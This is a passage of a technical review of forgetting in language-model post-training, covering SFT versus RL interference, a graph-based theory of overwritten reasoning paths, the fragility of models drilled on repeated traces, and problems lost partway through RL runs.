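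Some pairs of domains conflict much more than others. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on mathematics alone, its logic score fell from 31% to 15%. Science training lowered logic to 10% and MATH500 from 82.0% to 74.6%. Code training left logic unchanged and raised science from 34.9% to 38.4%. In their first experiment with this model, they report that SFT in stages lowered scores by an average of 23.1%. That figure averages relative changes, and about three-quarters of it comes from logic, which fell from 31% to 9%. The average loss in percentage points was 7.9.

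Zhu and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and RL through gradients, the directions in which each task pushes the weights. They measure interference between tasks i and j by the expected inner product of their gradients, and prove that

$$|I_{\text{SFT}}(i,j)| \le M_i M_j, \qquad |I_{\text{GRPO}}(i,j)| \le V_i V_j.$$

M bounds the typical size of a task's gradients, and V bounds how much the gradients differ within a group of answers to the same prompt. The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, as in the earlier example with eight attempts, so whatever the group's gradients have in common cancels. The bound for GRPO therefore depends only on the differences between them. In the measurements, SFT gradients had a size of about 7, and the differences within a GRPO group were about 0.01.

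This better explains why RL does little harm than why SFT does so much. An upper bound limits interference but does not show that SFT comes near the limit. The bound also does not depend on the sign of the inner product, though a large positive value would mean the two tasks help each other.

Two more studies find losses under staged SFT. *TRACE* (2026) compares fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine and code in that order with training on all three together. Staged training averaged between 3 and 9 points lower in four comparisons and slightly higher in a fifth. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science, tool use and medical questions one after another. With SFT, each skill declined rapidly once training moved to the next, while with self-distillation the model kept earlier skills as it learned new ones. The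 science targets were GPT-4o answers that reached the right result, not long traces from a reasoning model. The paper plots each skill on a scale from the starting score to the best score either method reached, which makes the pattern clear but doesn't show how many points the model lost.

Developers of larger pipelines use RL in stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training on general domains such as instruction following before specialised ones such as mathematics and code, so that general training cannot overwrite specialised skills. The Qwen3 team put general RL last, and their mathematics score fell slightly. *Nemotron-Cascade* still predicts forgetting if a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, for example if it favours short answers after training on detailed working, and especially if the prompts are similar. A theory of forgetting in SFT defines conflict and similarity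 exactly.

### How a later task overwrites an earlier path

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) models reasoning as a walk on a graph. Each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and each edge is a possible next step. States that differ only by routine rewriting form a cluster. Steps within a cluster are easy, but training has to teach the decisive steps between clusters. A task has a fixed input, a starting state and a target cluster, and several paths may reach the target.

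At state u, the model chooses the next state v with probability

$$\pi(v \mid u,x) = \frac{\exp(x \cdot w_{u,v})}{\sum_z \exp(x \cdot w_{u,z})},$$

where x is a list of numbers describing the task and each edge has its own weights w. This formula is called a softmax. The probabilities at a state add up to one, so making one step more likely makes the others less likely. SFT raises the probability of every step along the paths it teaches, including the routine ones.

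Suppose the model has learned an old task and SFT begins on a new one. An old path conflicts with the new task if it shares a state with the new paths and takes a step from there that none of them takes. The two tasks have different target clusters, so an old path that shares any state with the new paths must diverge from them at some point. In this model, a single shared state is enough for a conflict.

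Write θ for the fraction of old correct paths that conflict. Let Π₀ be the old task's success rate just before the new training, and Πₙ its success rate after n updates. Finally, let C(φ) be the largest total probability, just before the new training, of any set containing at most a fraction φ of the old correct paths. Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pi_0 - C(\theta) \;\le\; \Pi_n \;\le\; C(1-\theta) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\theta\,N_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{n^{\nu}}\Big(1+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{B}\Big)\right)^{\!\lambda}\right).$$

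N is the number of correct paths for a task, B is the batch size, and ν, between 0 and ½, sets how quickly the update steps shrink. The exponent λ measures how much the two tasks' inputs overlap and must be positive. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. As n grows, the last term vanishes. Conflicting paths lose all their probability, other paths keep theirs unchanged, and the old success rate can't exceed C(1 − θ).

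Uemura and Suzuki remark that conflicts add up over tasks. For example, an old task might have ten equally likely correct paths and a success rate of 90%, so each path has a probability of 9%. If a later task conflicts with three of them, long training lowers the success rate to 63%. If another task then conflicts with four of the original ten, and one of those four was already lost, only three more paths are lost. The four that remain give a success rate of 36%, which is 40% of the original rate.

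The bound can be nearly useless when the paths contribute unequally. Suppose one of the ten paths supplies 91% of the old successes and the other nine supply 1% each. If six paths conflict, the old task keeps 94% of its success rate when the main path is not among them and only 4% when it is. The theorem's upper limit is 94% in both cases because it depends on how many paths conflict, not on which ones.

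Self-distillation behaves differently because its hints name only the decisive steps of a correct path. The model samples its own path, and training changes its choices only at states where the hint applies. Theorem 3 states that, after any number of later tasks, the success rate on an old task is still at least

$$1 - O(KM\epsilon_1) - O(KM\xi)$$

with high probability. K is the number of clusters, and M is the largest number of correct exits from any cluster for one task. The chance that the starting model heads for a wrong exit is of order ε₁, and ξ is an error that shrinks as the model trains on the old task. Every correct decisive step also remains at least as likely as it was when training on that task ended.

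Unlike SFT, self-distillation does not correct the starting model's routine mistakes, so the ε₁ term remains however long training lasts. With SFT, the success rate on the current task can approach 100%.

### Two tests of the theory

Uemura and Suzuki first built an artificial graph that satisfies their assumptions, with 13 clusters and four tasks of ten correct paths each. They trained on the tasks in order, with two million updates per task, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the average success rates after the fourth task.

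| Task | Correct paths in conflict with later tasks | After SFT | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0.3% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 10.0% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 30.4% | 98.0% |
| 4 | no later task | over 99.99% | 98.0% |

The SFT results closely follow the count of surviving paths. Task 1 had four conflicting paths after the second task, seven after the third and all ten after the fourth. The missing 2% under self-distillation also fits the theory. The researchers set ε₁ to 0.02, which gives the correct exit a probability of 1/1.02, or 98.0%, and self-distillation does not change that probability. This agreement is a useful check on the formulas, especially since Uemura and Suzuki disclose that AI helped them prove the bounds in Theorem 4. It is not evidence about language models, because the graph was built to match the theory.

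The second experiment used a real model, Qwen3-1.7B. Uemura and Suzuki collected 4,800 of its solutions to algebra and probability problems and grouped the intermediate steps into 160 states. They then trained the same model to choose the next state from a list of labelled options, first on algebra and then for 16 updates on probability. The model succeeded if it reached the state for a correct answer within 192 steps. The figures are averages over four seeds.

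| Training on probability | Probability success | Algebra success |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.5% | 94.9% |
| SFT | 64.7% | 71.1% |
| Self-distillation, all visited states weighted equally | 54.7% | 95.0% |
| Self-distillation, hinted states only | 75.7% | 95.4% |

SFT lowered the algebra score by 23.7 points, while self-distillation did not lower it at all. At an intermediate setting, self-distillation reached 62.3% on probability, close to the SFT result, with algebra still at 95.3%, so learning less does not explain why self-distillation forgot less.

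But we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the SFT loss, because Uemura and Suzuki tried 16 batches of probability paths and built the training set from the four that did the most damage to algebra. In the self-distillation runs, when the model took a step from which it could no longer finish in time, a search of the graph supplied a better one. A developer would rarely have this help. The model also chose labels on a map of earlier solutions and wrote no mathematics during this training, so the experiment does not measure whether it could still solve algebra problems.

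### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorems assume that every edge has its own weights, so training cannot affect a state that the new paths never visit, and paths without a conflict are preserved exactly. A language model uses the same weights for every state, so an update can disturb steps unrelated to the new task. It can also improve them, as when code training raised the science score in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

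The theory also does not allow for lasting recovery under SFT, because it predicts that over long training a later task either leaves an old path unchanged or suppresses it. Qwen3.5-9B's recovery on code from 9.3% to 61.3% does not fit this prediction, and neither does the result in which the last domain of a sequence finished below its starting score.

The graph must also have no loops, but in real traces the model often goes back to an earlier step to check it. The graph built from Qwen3-1.7B's solutions contained loops, and Uemura and Suzuki had to remove them from the SFT examples.

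Under Theorem 4, any overlap between the inputs (λ above zero) leads to the same end point, and the amount of overlap affects only the speed of forgetting. For example, a state might have two possible next steps that are equally likely at first under both tasks. If new training reduces the probability of one step to one in a million under the new task's input, its probability under the old task's input falls to about 1.5 in a million with λ = 0.97, as in the artificial graph, but only to about 20% with λ = 0.1. Two weakly related domains could therefore coexist for much longer than any practical training run, even though the theorem predicts eventual loss.

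Uemura and Suzuki's most important assumption for self-distillation is that tasks with overlapping inputs never need different decisive steps from the same state. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Theorem 3 relies heavily on it, because it means that a later hint at a shared state can only reinforce the step that the old task needs. If one task requires substitution at a certain point and a similar task requires a diagram, a hint for the second task would make substitution less likely. The clash between short answers and detailed working in *Nemotron-Cascade* is this kind of conflict, which Theorem 3 does not cover.

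## Repeated worked solutions and the next round of training

Good reasoning traces are expensive to collect, so developers often train on a small set many times. s1 and LIMO both do this, on the view that pretraining has already given the model most of the knowledge it needs. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, argue that a few well-chosen traces are enough to make the model use that knowledge. They chose their problems from tens of millions of candidates. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, found that training on their full pool of 59,000 traces gave no substantial gain over training on a selected 1,000. Other developers have copied the recipe. *m1* (2025), for example, describes a medical reasoning model trained with s1's settings, including its five passes over the data.

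Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the repetition itself helps. They trained three base models for 51,200 updates each, with one trace per update, and varied only the number of distinct traces. The table shows average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

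| Passes | Distinct traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, after 128 passes over 400 traces than after one pass over 51,200. Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish its responses. After a single pass, the model finished only 24% of them within 30,000 tokens, so it couldn't score much above 25%. After 32 passes, it finished about 89%. The correctness of the traces mattered less. In a separate test with 16 passes, Olmo3-7B reached 40.0% on AIME 2024 after training on another model's failed attempts and 37.3% after training on that model's correct ones.

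Repetition also seemed safe for older skills. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Olmo3-7B's score fell less after many passes over 200 traces than after one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. But Kopiczko and colleagues measured all these scores immediately after the reasoning training, before any of the further training that a released model often goes through.

### Equal scores before the next stage, unequal scores after it

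In a preprint of September 2026, Sheikh tested how well such reasoning survives. Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base for the same amount, 140 updates of 32 worked solutions each. The solutions were the model's own correct answers to competition mathematics problems, with the reasoning written out, so they taught it little it could not already do.

The copies differed only in how often they were trained on the same text. The drilled model was trained on 579 solutions, one per problem, an average of 7.7 times each. The once-trained model was trained on 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each. The fresh-solution model was trained on the same 579 problems as the drilled model, in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution almost every time.

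Each copy then went through a second stage of training that did not teach mathematics. The most realistic version was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions and responses, at the same learning rate (the size of each update) as the reasoning training. Two shorter stress tests made 20 updates at three times that rate. One used 640 of the same instructions, and the other used short programming puzzles with only the answers as targets, which rewards answering without reasoning.

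Sheikh measured accuracy on 221 of the harder problems in MATH-500, with four attempts at each. Every response began with the marker that opens the reasoning block, so the models always started to reason. The table also includes three models that trained on long traces from a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Scores are percentages, and a dash means the experiment did not include that test.

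| Reasoning training | Before the next stage | After one pass of instructions | After instruction stress test | After answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| **Own solutions** | | | | |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| **gpt-oss-120b traces** | | | | |
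| Drilled | 95.0 | – | 33.7 | 1.1 |
| Once-trained | 96.3 | – | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Fresh traces | 96.0 | – | 95.4 | 95.4 |

All the models scored nearly the same before the next stage. After one pass of instruction training, the model trained on repeated solutions had lost 9.6 points more than the model trained on them once (95% interval 6.9 to 12.4). It also finished well below the starting model, so the later stage had damaged an ability the model had before any reasoning training.

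The repeated text, rather than the small number of problems, seems to have made the drilled model fragile. The fresh-solution model saw the same few problems just as often, yet it stayed within a point of the once-trained model in all three later stages.

However, the fresh-solution model also saw nearly eight times as many distinct solutions, so the drilled model might have suffered from having too few solutions rather than from repeating them. An early checkpoint of the drilled model is evidence against this. After 20 updates, it had seen each of the 579 solutions about once, and it scored 94.5% and 94.3% after the two stress tests. The small set was harmless when the model had seen each solution about once, although the comparison is imperfect because the checkpoint had also had only a seventh of the training.

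The damage appeared somewhere between 3.3 and 7.7 passes. At 3.3 passes, the drilled model still scored at least 92.8% after both stress tests. The s1 recipe uses five passes, which is within that range, and LIMO uses fifteen, which is above it. But both recipes update all of a model's weights, while Sheikh trained only small added weights, known as low-rank adapters (LoRA), so the damage may begin at a different number of passes in s1 and LIMO.

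The learning rate of the later stage strongly affected the size of the loss. After 60 updates on instructions at the original rate, the drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained model. With 60 updates at three times that rate, the difference rose to 55.2 points. Training on a broad mix of chat data at the original rate gave a difference of 10.3 points, so the problem was not confined to one set of instructions.

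### Short answers and a lost habit

The drilled model mostly failed by stopping early. After the answer-only stress test, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model, and 40.3% of its responses had no answer in the required box. Formatting explains only a small part of the loss. When Sheikh also accepted correct final numbers outside the box, the drilled model gained 9.7 points, but its loss was still 64.0 points larger than the once-trained model's.

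The scores in the table would be very different if the test had not opened the reasoning block for the models. After the instruction stress test, none of the 9B models that Sheikh checked, including the starting model, opened its reasoning block unprompted, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled and once-trained models were 9.7 points apart, compared with 35.4 when the test opened the block. Twist and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned reasoning models on data without traces. Avoiding repetition kept the once-trained model able to reason, but it would still have lost most of its accuracy for a user who did not prompt it to do so.

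### How much the effect varies

The confidence intervals in the preprint account for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs, so Sheikh repeated the experiment with new problems, orders and initial adapter weights. The table shows how many more points the drilled model lost than the matching once-trained model.

| Model and training texts | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test | Gentler stage |
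|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, first run | 36.2 | 73.1 | 13.1 |
| 9B, first run, another 579 solutions | 12.6 | 88.6 | – |
| 9B, second run | 61.1 | – | 13.1 |
| 9B, third run | 48.9 | – | 17.8 |
| 9B, gpt-oss-120b traces | 59.6 | 92.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 38.3 | 72.1 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 59.2 | 40.0 | – |

The drilled model lost more in every case, but the amount varied almost fivefold under the instruction stress test, even with the same 9B model and its own solutions. The gentler stage gave more consistent results. A single run can therefore show the direction of the effect, but not how much a particular model will lose.

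For the 35B model, only the comparison between the trained models is fair, because they continued with their existing adapters while the starting model, which had no reasoning training, began the stage with a new one. Under the instruction stress test, the once-trained model kept 91.0%, compared with 50.8% for the drilled model. The starting model fell from 96.0% to 48.1%.

The effect also appeared in a number puzzle, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Two models trained repeatedly on samples from an RL-trained teacher lost about 70 points in the answer-only stage. The teacher and a copy trained about once on each of the teacher's samples lost at most 4.2 points over 20 updates. Sheikh had predicted that accuracy would hold through 80 updates, but by then the teacher had fallen to 21.4%, measured with a shorter limit on response length.

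That was one of 70 predictions that Sheikh registered before collecting the data. Fifty held, 17 failed at least in part, and three could not be judged. Twelve of the failures were on the number puzzle, but some of the others limit the main claim. Sheikh expected the drilled model trained on gpt-oss-120b traces to lose at least 10 points more than its once-trained counterpart in the gentler stage, but it lost only 6.9 more. Training on those traces also made the model's writing only slightly more like gpt-oss-120b's, so the experiment tests repetition of a stronger model's texts more than the full s1 or LIMO recipe.

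Registering the predictions makes it less likely that Sheikh picked favourable results afterwards. Sheikh also discloses that an AI system wrote the code and text under human direction, and reports an independent audit that recomputed the main results from the raw files. Still, all these runs come from one preprint and use LoRA.

### Overconfidence is not enough to explain it

Since accuracy gave no warning, Sheikh looked for another difference between the models before the next stage. The measure was how much less likely the starting model's own solutions had become under each trained model:

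$$B = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P}\big[\log p_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big].$$

Here y is a solution sampled from the starting model, P is the set of token positions in y, and each p is a model's probability for the next token given the text so far. B estimates the forward KL per token, which Shenfeld and colleagues relate to forgetting.

B was 0.111 for the drilled model, meaning that it gave each token of those solutions about 10% less probability on average. For the once-trained model, B was only 0.0004. About 63% of the drilled model's B came from what Sheikh calls over-sharpening, where the model's most likely token was the same as the starting model's but had a higher probability.

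To test whether excess certainty causes the fragility, Sheikh trained another model to be more certain without repeating any text. Its training solutions were sampled from the starting model at a lower temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. This sharpened model reached a B of 0.082, about three-quarters of the drilled model's, yet it scored 95.0% and 92.4% after the two stress tests. The drops in its score were within two points of the once-trained model's.

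So a large B does not by itself make a model fragile. There may still be a threshold between 0.082 and 0.111, but the drilled model's B was only 0.016 after 3.3 passes, so the experiments don't show precisely where it became fragile. A model with a small B can also be fragile. On the number puzzle, mixing samples from the starting model into one model's drilling kept its B below 0.01, but that model still lost 27.1 points in the answer-only stage.

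Two other explanations are possible. The drilled model fits a few hundred particular texts more closely than the sharpened model does, and the later stage may disrupt that close fit. Drilling may also make the adapter more sensitive to any change in its weights. Sheikh did not test either explanation directly. The later stage was expected to push the drilled model further from the starting model's reasoning, but the model moved slightly closer while its accuracy fell, which complicates the explanation.

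The drilled model had not memorised its training texts. Its most probable next token matched 90.7% of the tokens in those texts, compared with 85.1% for the starting model. Kopiczko and colleagues found a similar figure, 92.2%, for Olmo3-7B after eight passes, and they suggest continuing until the match is nearly complete. If the two settings are comparable, their stopping rule takes a model past the point where Sheikh found damage. They did not train their models further, so they could not have seen this damage.

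### Recovery and replay

A little more reasoning training reversed almost all the damage. Sheikh trained the weakened models on the starting model's correct solutions to new problems and measured the share of the gap that k updates closed:

$$R_k = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{ref}} - a_0}.$$

In this formula, a₀ is the drilled model's accuracy after the stress test, aₖ is its accuracy after k updates of recovery training, and a_ref is the once-trained model's accuracy after the same stress test. After the instruction stress test, one update raised the drilled model's accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates, on a total of 160 examples, raised it to 93.9% and closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Even the model that had fallen to 1.1% after drilling on gpt-oss-120b traces reached 91.5% after five updates.

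The recovery did not need new mathematics. Sheikh also took the two models drilled on their own solutions and trained them on the starting model's reasoning about ordinary chat requests, only about 1% to 1.5% of which were worked mathematics problems. Twenty updates closed 98% of the gap after the instruction stress test and 97% after the answer-only one. Sheikh concludes that the later stage had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it. However, the chat responses contain samples of the starting model's reasoning as well as showing where a reasoning block begins and ends, and those samples may have helped the models recover.

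Prompting alone worked less well. Adapting a technique from s1, Sheikh added "Wait" when a response ended early or lacked a boxed answer and let the model continue, up to eight times. This recovered 41% of the drilled model's extra loss after the instruction stress test but only 6.5% after the answer-only test.

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, which may be one reason recovery took only five updates. Full fine-tuning changes those weights, and the experiment does not establish whether five updates would still be enough.

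Mixing some of the old solutions into the later training, a form of replay, prevented most of the loss. In the gentler stage, Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25%) with examples from the model's own reasoning training. The drilled model's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1, and with gpt-oss-120b traces it fell from 6.9 points to −0.9. Both results are consistent with no extra loss. The replayed examples protected the model even though they were the same repeated texts that had made it fragile. Sheikh did not use replay in the stress tests.

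Someone who adapts a released model can use this remedy only if they have access to its reasoning data. Ye et al. and Muennighoff et al. published their data, but many developers do not publish theirs. The original model's developer can also avoid the problem by sampling a new solution each time training returns to a problem, which in this experiment required eight correct solutions per problem.

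### When the procedure is new

Qwen3.5-9B-Base already solved 94.7% of the test problems, so reasoning training could add almost nothing. To test repetition when a model has more to learn, Sheikh chose multiplication of two five-digit numbers in base 7, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The starting model solved 0.2% within the limit. It solved most of a small sample with four times as many tokens, so the training had to teach a shorter procedure more than the arithmetic itself. The table shows accuracy in percent.

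| Training | Before the next stage | After the gentler stage | After the instruction stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| Once-trained | 66.3 | 50.8 | 0.4 |
| Fresh solutions | 58.1 | 38.7 | 0.4 |

Here repetition mainly reduced learning. Before the next stage began, the drilled model scored 28.4 points lower than the once-trained model. In the gentler stage it lost fewer points (11.3 compared with 15.5) but a somewhat larger share of what it had learned (29.9% compared with 23.4%). The fresh-solution model lost the largest share, 33.4%. All three models lost the new skill in the stress test. Fresh solutions therefore did not protect a newly learned procedure, although they had protected an established one.

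This result seems to conflict with the large gains from repetition that Kopiczko and colleagues found. A possible explanation is that repetition helps a model learn when to finish a long trace, while varied examples help it learn a procedure. In the base-7 task, the once-trained model finished nearly all its responses within the limit after a single pass, so repetition could do little to raise its completion rate.

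The two studies also leave open whether repetition is worthwhile when another stage of training follows. Repetition raised Olmo3-7B's average by about 21 points. It would still be worthwhile if the model then lost an extra 10 points in the next stage, as in Sheikh's milder tests, but not if it lost an extra 36, as in the first instruction stress test. Neither study measured both the gain and the later loss in a model with that much room to improve.

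### When the next stage is reinforcement learning

Many pipelines follow SFT with RL on the same kind of problem, and there too a high score after SFT can mislead. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT on mathematical traces, followed by GRPO, and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics tests. Mistral-NeMo-12B scored higher before RL with eight passes over the SFT data than with two, but lower after RL. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score substantially, but more passes led to a worse result after RL.

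The RL stage in these experiments trains models on mathematics, so a model can improve during it and still finish behind one that started lower and improved more. A lower final score therefore does not necessarily mean forgetting. In one comparison with Llama3-8B, the model trained on more varied, unrepeated data scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on repeated data after SFT, but 5.9 points higher after RL. Some of the repeated runs also used a larger learning rate, so repetition may not account for the whole difference.

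Mild repetition did no harm. In most of the experiments by Kang and colleagues, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. This fits Sheikh's finding that the 9B model was still robust after 3.3 passes.

Among the Llama3-8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Kang and colleagues found two better predictors, including the loss on held-out reasoning traces, which rises sharply when a model has had too many passes over its training data. Kopiczko and colleagues saw the same rise but judged held-out loss unreliable because accuracy was still improving. The two findings are compatible because held-out loss can predict how much a model will gain from RL even if it is a poor guide to the model's current accuracy.

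The other predictor is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem succeeds. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the estimate for k attempts at that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has an average accuracy of 1.6% on it but a Pass@64 of about 69%. Both are zero for a problem it never solves. The difference matters because GRPO can reinforce a rare success.

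When Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples and passes, the rank correlation between the score after SFT and the score after RL was 0.75 for Llama3-8B and 0.78 for Mistral-NeMo-12B. Using held-out loss to predict the score after RL raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.90, and using Pass@64 raised them to 0.95 and 0.92. The comparison covers only 16 Llama models and ten Mistral models, and Kang and colleagues used each model's best result from at least four RL runs. They also limited every response to about 8,000 tokens, which could penalise models that had learned to write long traces. Held-out loss can rank only models trained on data from the same source. Pass@64 also worked across different datasets, but it requires at least 64 attempts per question.

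## Problems solved early in a training run and lost later in it

Kang and colleagues judged each model by its score at the end of RL, as most developers do. That score doesn't show which problems the model solved partway through training and then lost. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call such losses temporal forgetting. They looked for them by testing checkpoints saved during RL on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at some checkpoint, but only nine at the final one.

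### Counting losses within a run

The Temporal Forgetting Score is the share of test questions that at least one saved checkpoint answered correctly but the final checkpoint got wrong. The table shows an invented run with five problems and four checkpoints.

| Problem | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Final checkpoint | Forgotten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | no |
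| B | wrong | right | right | wrong | yes |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | right | no |
| D | right | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | |

The model solved four of the five problems at some point, which gives an Ever Correct Score of 80%. Subtracting the final accuracy gives the Temporal Forgetting Score:

$$P_{\text{TFS}} = P_{\text{ECS}} - P_{\text{FT}} = 80\% - 60\% = 20\%.$$

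Accuracy never falls in this run, even though the model stops solving problem B between the last two checkpoints. Over the same interval it starts solving problem D again, so accuracy does not change.

Li and colleagues trained each of three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on correct solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and saved eight checkpoints per run. Each cell in the table gives final accuracy and then the Temporal Forgetting Score, both as percentages of all questions.

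| Model and method | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 39.7 / 19.0 | 73.8 / 15.8 | 33.8 / 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 40.1 / 15.7 | 69.8 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 18.8 / 17.3 | 55.6 / 17.4 | 26.8 / 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 11.0 / 15.0 | 36.2 / 29.8 | 13.1 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 41.0 / 16.3 | 79.8 / 6.4 | 32.8 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | 43.9 / 19.0 | 76.4 / 14.2 | 30.8 / 49.0 |

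The scores range from 6.4% to 56.1%. GRPO scores lower than SFT in seven of the nine comparisons, but the averages are not far apart, at 24.2% for GRPO and 29.7% for SFT. Li and colleagues define the score as a share of all questions but sometimes describe the range as a share of the final model's errors, which understates the losses. For example, the 6.4% of MATH-500 questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost make up about 32% of those it got wrong after GRPO.

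On two smaller tests, AIME 2024 and a set from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the scores ranged from 6.7% to 30%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME was the same before and after GRPO, at two of 30 problems, but its checkpoints had solved seven different problems between them.

### How much could be luck

A model often solves a problem on some attempts and fails it on others. Suppose its chance of success on a problem is p at every one of n checkpoints, and it gets one independent attempt at each. The problem looks forgotten if the last attempt fails and any earlier one succeeds, which has probability

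$$(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^{n-1}\right].$$

If a model has a constant 50% chance of solving a problem, the problem will look forgotten in 49.6% of cases with eight checkpoints. Chance alone could account for the MATH-500 result of Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO. A model that always solved 58% of the problems, solved another 32% half the time and never solved the rest would have nearly the same final accuracy and Temporal Forgetting Score.

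The GPQA scores deserve the least weight. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed every answer would be right 25% of the time and have a Temporal Forgetting Score of about 65%. The highest score in the study, 56.1%, came from a model whose final accuracy was 25.3%, so most of its apparent forgetting may reflect lucky guesses earlier in training.

Li and colleagues tried to limit chance variation with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so testing the same checkpoint twice should give the same answer. But this method gives only one answer per checkpoint, and a slight change in the weights can alter an early token and, as a result, the rest of the trace. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't show whether the model's chance of success has fallen.

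Their second experiment is better evidence because it used 64 sampled responses per problem. In temporal sampling, the model's attempts come from several recent checkpoints in turn instead of only the last one. If checkpoint j solves a problem with probability $r_j$ and makes $k_j$ attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-r_j)^{k_j}.$$

Spreading the attempts across checkpoints helps when an earlier checkpoint is better at a particular problem. If every checkpoint had the same success rate, it would make no difference. For example, if the final checkpoint never solves a problem but an earlier one solves it 10% of the time, eight attempts by the earlier checkpoint have a 57% chance of at least one success.

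Li and colleagues compared 64 attempts spread across eight GRPO checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B with 64 attempts from the final checkpoint alone. The table shows the approximate gain in percentage points under three ways of scoring the attempts.

| Test | At least one attempt is right | Most common answer is right | Answer preferred by a reward model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19 | 8 | 7 |
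| AMC 2023 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

These gains suggest that some of the loss was real, although the checkpoints come from one run and the tests are small (a gain of 19 points on AIME 2024 is about six problems). The first column is of limited use to someone who can't check which of the 64 answers is correct. Taking the most common answer avoids that check but still requires storing and running several models. Li and colleagues found that temporal sampling also worked with LoRA checkpoints, which take up much less space.

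### Testing the same problems hundreds of times

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) controls for luck much more strictly. The researchers followed an RL run with automatically checked rewards and gave the model 320 attempts at each of 150 problems. At step 50 it solved 91 problems at least once. By step 275 it could no longer solve 33 of them and had gained no new ones.

Chance can't explain this pattern, because if the success rates had stayed the same, a problem would have been as likely to go from unsolved to solved as from solved to unsolved. A problem with no successes in 320 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.9%, so the solutions may have become very rare rather than disappeared. Even so, the result shows that forgetting can happen within an RL run, however much of Li and colleagues' scores comes from chance.

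The share of workable types of operation that appeared in the model's correct answers rose from 17.8% before the run to 53.8% at step 50, then fell at every later checkpoint, to 25.3% by step 275. The peak at step 50 makes later losses easier to find.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible reason for such losses in a model that reasons about images and text. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem while all attempts at it succeed, but updates for other problems still change the shared weights, so the model can drift away from a solution it had mastered. GRPO can correct the drift only if the problem returns to a training batch, which may not happen in a run that makes a single pass over the data.

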